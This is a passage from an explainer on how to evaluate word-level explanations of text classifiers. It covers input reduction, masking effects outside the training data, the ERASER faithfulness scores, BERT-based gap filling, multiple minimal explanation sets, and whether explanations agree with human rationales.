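The figures are percentages, except in the first row, which measures overlap with the correct answer. When workers chose between a fragment and the same number of random words, they picked each about half the time in most cases.

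Feng and colleagues blame overconfidence. Ordinary training rewards high confidence in the right label but never trains the model to have low confidence on nonsense. They retrained the models to give less certain outputs on the fragments. Accuracy on ordinary inputs barely changed, and questions about a paragraph were now reduced to an average of 4.97 words instead of 2.27. One question that had been reduced to "did" now kept "spend Astor money on ?". The remedy was only partial, because the workers still did much worse on most of the new fragments than on full inputs.

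Removing words can change the importance of those that remain. In one question, "advertisement" was the most important word at one step and the least important at the next. The last remaining word, "did", may have become important only because the others were gone, so its survival doesn't show that the model relied on it in the original decision.

But some fragments may reveal a real fault. When Feng and colleagues gave 150 SNLI fragments to a network with a different design, it made the same prediction 81.3 per cent of the time, far more often than expected if the fragments exploited quirks of one network. Both networks may have learned the same shortcuts from SNLI, since a model can partly predict its labels without seeing the first sentence.

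No one appears to have repeated this experiment directly on current language models. *BERT & Family Eat Word Salad* (2021) reports a similar weakness in models related to BERT, whose predictions mostly stayed the same after changes that destroyed the text's meaning. *How Much Prompt Is Enough?* (2026) describes cutting an average of 65.3 per cent of the characters from prompts that contained worked examples, without changing the content of the outputs. For Llama-3.3-70B, the cut reached 87.3 per cent. This shows that much of the text in such prompts is redundant, which is less surprising than a model confidently answering the single word "did".

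*Prompt Minimization* (2026) suggests that the shortest prompt that preserves an output may clarify which information a model relies on most. Input reduction gives reason for caution about that inference, because in one case it left only the word "did" and the output stayed the same.

### Texts unlike the training data

More generally, the objection is that texts with missing words are out of distribution, meaning they differ from the texts the classifier was trained on. Earlier critics said that we therefore can't tell whether the missing information or the unfamiliar input changed the output. Hase and colleagues consider this argument too weak because, for a given trained model, removing the words did cause the change, and a model that had learned from such texts would be a different model.

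Hase and colleagues' own objection is that people expect an explanation to reflect what the classifier has learned from its data, but on unfamiliar inputs its output also depends on accidents such as the random weights it started training with. Hase and colleagues call an explanation "socially misaligned" when it conveys something other than what people expect.

They illustrate this with a BERT model trained to classify single words from a sentiment dictionary. Masking the word leaves only a mask token, which never occurred in the training data. Suppose two copies of the model, trained from different starting weights, both give "superb" a 0.95 probability of being positive, but one gives the mask token 0.6 and the other 0.3. Masking "superb" changes the label only in the second copy, although both have learned the same thing about the word.

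As a remedy, Hase and colleagues propose including damaged texts in the training data. For each training text, they added a copy with the same label that kept a random 5, 10, 20 or 50 per cent of the tokens. Accuracy on ordinary texts fell by an average of 0.7 percentage points across six data sets. Accuracy on damaged texts rose by up to 22.9 points, and the choice of removal operator then made almost no difference.

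If "the film" is all that remains of a positive review, Feng and colleagues train the model to be unsure, while Hase and colleagues train it to answer "positive". The second approach can also make the model unsure, because "the film" will be left over from negative reviews too, and the model should learn how often each label goes with it. Neither approach helps explain a decision that an existing classifier has already made, since retraining produces a new classifier.

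Hase and colleagues tested BERT and RoBERTa, and later work has developed their principle without repeating the comparison on current models. *Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models* (2023) combines training on masked texts with a statistical check that such texts are no longer out of distribution. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) defines an explanation as faithful only if it predicts the effect of a change to the input and the model was trained on inputs changed in that way. A flipping set predicts such an effect, but most classifiers have not been trained on inputs changed in that way.

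*From Plausible to Actionable* (2026), a position paper, argues that removing or masking input is an unreliable test for general-purpose language models, because they can ignore the input and answer from what they learned in training. For example, a model might label a review of a famous film positive even after every word of praise is removed, because its training data reflected the film's reputation. *Sentence-Level Attribution for Black-Box Large Language Model Outputs via Energy-Based Surrogates* (2026) reports a related problem with generated biographies, where removing the source sentences had a limited effect because the models could write plausible text from memory.

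### What the ERASER scores measure

Researchers who compare explanation methods usually measure changes in confidence instead of counting label changes. The standard scores come from ERASER, a benchmark that DeYoung and colleagues published in 2020, which also includes texts in which people have marked the evidence for the label. Let p(D) be the probability that the classifier gives to its predicted label for the full document D, and let E be the set of words in the explanation. The scores are

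comprehensiveness = p(D) − p(D without E)

sufficiency = p(D) − p(E alone).

A good explanation has high comprehensiveness, meaning that confidence falls when its words are removed, and low sufficiency, meaning that confidence persists when only those words remain. Hase and colleagues average both scores over explanations of different lengths, from 5 to 50 per cent of the text.

In the toy text, the score of 3.5 corresponds to a probability of 0.971. Removing "superb" lowers the probability to 0.378, and keeping only "superb" lowers it to 0.622. These drops give the set {superb} a comprehensiveness of 0.593 and a sufficiency of 0.349.

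Neither score depends on the threshold. A fall from 0.97 to 0.55 counts as 0.42 even though the label stays the same, while a fall from 0.52 to 0.48 counts as only 0.04 even though the label changes. The scores also don't require a set to be minimal. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) describes versions closer to flipping sets and keep-only sets. For each k, they record whether removing the k most important portions of the input changes the label and whether keeping only those portions preserves it, then average the results over k. *Noiser* (2025) uses softer versions that mask part of each token's vector in proportion to the token's importance, so the words in an explanation don't all count equally.

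Hase and colleagues used the ERASER scores to compare eight ways of finding explanations, each limited to about 1,000 runs of the classifier. One tries random sets of words and keeps the best. Another, parallel local search, starts from ten random sets and repeatedly replaces each with a similar set that scores better. The table shows results for SNLI in percentage points. "Ordinary" is a standard BERT classifier, and "retrained" is one also trained on damaged texts.

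| Method | Sufficiency: ordinary | Sufficiency: retrained | Comprehensiveness: ordinary | Comprehensiveness: retrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 20.0 | 27.1 | 82.2 | 75.3 |
| Anchors | 11.9 | 31.0 | 55.7 | 48.9 |
| Random search | −1.5 | 15.4 | 87.4 | 84.6 |
| Parallel local search | −1.7 | 14.2 | 88.0 | 86.2 |

Parallel local search was the only method that consistently beat random search across the data sets. Random search beat LIME on sufficiency in nine of ten comparisons. The poor result for anchors counts less against the method, because it was designed for precision and coverage, not for these scores.

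The negative values mean that the ordinary classifier was more confident when given only the selected words than when given the full text. This difference disappeared in the retrained classifier. Comprehensiveness also fell on every data set, by up to 24 points under random search. Hase and colleagues explain that it is easier to push a model's confidence to an extreme with inputs it has never learned to interpret.

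Removing a set of words may change the label because the classifier relied on those words, or because it happens to handle the leftover text badly. A search for the smallest set returns whichever kind is smaller, so a more thorough search can find more accidental label changes as well as shorter explanations.

### Filling the gaps

If damaged text is the problem, filling the gaps with plausible words might solve it. Pham and colleagues tested this on BERT classifiers for three data sets. They compared deleting a word with averaging over BERT's suggested replacements for it.

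An earlier study found that filling in worked better, but Pham and colleagues show that this result depended on the test. Both tests in the next table track the classifier's confidence as words are removed, most important first, up to 20 per cent of the text. The figures are for film-review sentences, and lower values are better.

| How the test removes words | Importance from deletion | Importance from filling in |
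|---|---|---|
| Deletes them | 0.424 | 0.473 |
| Replaces them with BERT's suggestions | 0.507 | 0.492 |

Each method scores best on the test that removes words the same way it does. Pham and colleagues expect the same bias in comprehensiveness and sufficiency. A flipping set found by deletion should therefore also be tested with another way of removing words. If the set changes the label under both, the change is less likely to be due only to how one of them damages the text.

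To avoid the bias, they also removed the top 10 per cent of words from every training and test text and retrained the classifier. Its accuracy fell from 92.6 per cent to 74.6 per cent with the deletion ranking and 76.2 per cent with the filling-in ranking, compared with 89.2 per cent when the words were chosen at random. Both rankings found words that mattered, but filling in had no advantage. The filling-in ranking was also less sensitive to changes in the classifier. When Pham and colleagues randomised the classifier's last layer, the importance of a word changed sign 71 per cent of the time with deletion and 62 per cent with filling in.

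Natural replacements did help LIME slightly in the retraining tests. LIME removes about half the words at a time, which lowered the classifiers' accuracy by 16 to 26 percentage points, while deleting a single token lowered it by only 1 to 5 points. The second premise is therefore more likely to hold for a flipping set of one or two words than for a keep-only set, which removes almost all of the text. It may still fail for a flipping set, which is by definition one of the unusual removals that changed the label.

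These results may not apply to current language models. In the test by Tan and colleagues, language models refilled masked words to reverse the sentiment, but the test didn't repeat the comparison between filling in words and deleting them.

### When several sets would do

If removing the words was the only relevant change, the label depended on them in the sense that it would have been different without them. It may also have depended on other words in this sense.

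The 810 different words in the explanations of 100 web pages, mentioned earlier, reflect both differences between pages and alternative explanations of the same page. The average number of explanations per page is better evidence that the same page can be explained in different ways. With the linear model, the search found an average of 25 per page, which Martens and Provost take as a sign that the evidence on the pages was highly redundant.

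A single set can mislead, depending on how the classifier combines the words. For example, two spam filters might both label a message containing "free" and "prize" as spam, one because it looks for either word and the other because it requires both.

| Filter | Minimal flipping sets | Minimal sufficient sets |
|---|---|---|
| Either word is enough | {free, prize} | {free}; {prize} |
| Both words are needed | {free}; {prize} | {free, prize} |

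For the first filter, a single flipping set contains both words, but a single sufficient set contains only one. The reverse is true for the second filter. Showing one set of each kind would therefore reveal both words for either filter, but in longer texts it may not reveal every word the classifier relied on. In the toy text, {superb} is a minimal flipping set and {superb, gripping} is a minimal fully sufficient set, but neither includes "warm" or "clever".

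Rival sets also let whoever provides the explanation choose which set to report. Suppose a classifier rejects job applications that contain both "gap" and "maternity". The employer could truthfully tell an applicant that the decision would have been different without the word "gap", and never mention "maternity".

One remedy is to report several sets, which takes little extra computation, but the first sets the search finds may be nearly identical. For one page, Martens and Provost list three sets of seven words that share six of them and differ only in whether the seventh is "ac", "access" or "all". Part of this similarity comes from the search, which extends a promising partial set with each remaining word in turn. The overlap doesn't show that the six shared words were indispensable, because a set the search never reached might contain none of them.

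A complete list of minimal flipping sets would show which words the classifier relied on. By the hitting-set duality, a word that belongs to all of them is enough on its own to hold the label, whichever other words are removed, and a word that belongs to none plays no part. An incomplete list, even a single small set, is good evidence that the words in it matter, because each made a difference once the others in its set were gone. It is poor evidence about the remaining words, which may belong to sets that the search didn't find.

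### Agreement with people and faithfulness to the model

*Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) defines faithfulness as reporting what the model does, rather than what a human would do with the same input. An explanation can therefore match human rationales (the passages that people mark as evidence) exactly and still be wrong about the classifier.

Researchers sometimes test explanations by how well they agree with the words people marked as important. Pham and colleagues give the usual reason, that a classifier that predicts human labels well should rely on the words people consider important. But a classifier can also predict well from shortcuts, like the sentiment classifier that relied on ratings such as "7/10". A faithful explanation of its decisions would include the rating, and would score badly if people had marked only the praise.

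Faithfulness and agreement with people sometimes increase together, but not always. Kalyvas and colleagues measured agreement as the share of a model's edits that fell inside passages that people had marked. The larger models, which were better at changing their own labels, also agreed more with people, with a rank correlation of 0.78 between size and agreement. The guided prompt tended to increase agreement but did not consistently make the edits more faithful.

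When an explanation makes no sense to people, the explanation, the classifier or the people may be wrong. Martens and Provost found pages that people had labelled harmless but the classifier had labelled adult. Some explanations showed that the classifier was probably right, while others showed that it had learned accidental patterns in its training data. Rejecting explanations because they seem strange would hide such faults. The crowd workers' confusion in the input-reduction experiment likewise shows that the fragments were unintelligible to people, but the fragments may still have described the model accurately.

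A more direct test of usefulness is whether people can predict what the classifier will do next. In the study of anchors with 26 students, described earlier, the rules helped participants predict a model's behaviour. Anchors are rules that people can apply to new cases, so this result may not extend to flipping sets, which describe a change to one document. Highlighted words also made people better at detecting fake reviews in a 2019 study cited by Pham and colleagues, but people could improve at that task without understanding the classifier.

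In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, Hong and Roth (2026) evaluate counterfactual simulatability, which is how well people can predict a language model's answers to altered inputs. Kalyvas and colleagues tested edits without users, and they acknowledge that their measures may not capture whether people understand an explanation or find it useful.

A study of whether explanations help people predict a classifier's decisions needs cases in which the classifier and its users disagree. Pham and colleagues' sentiment classifier agreed with the human labels 92.7 per cent of the time, so participants could predict most of its decisions by reading the reviews and ignoring the explanations. Testing participants on reviews that the classifier gets wrong would show whether the explanations taught them anything about it. Giving a comparison group randomly chosen words, like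 the random fragments in Feng and colleagues' experiment, would show whether the choice of words mattered.
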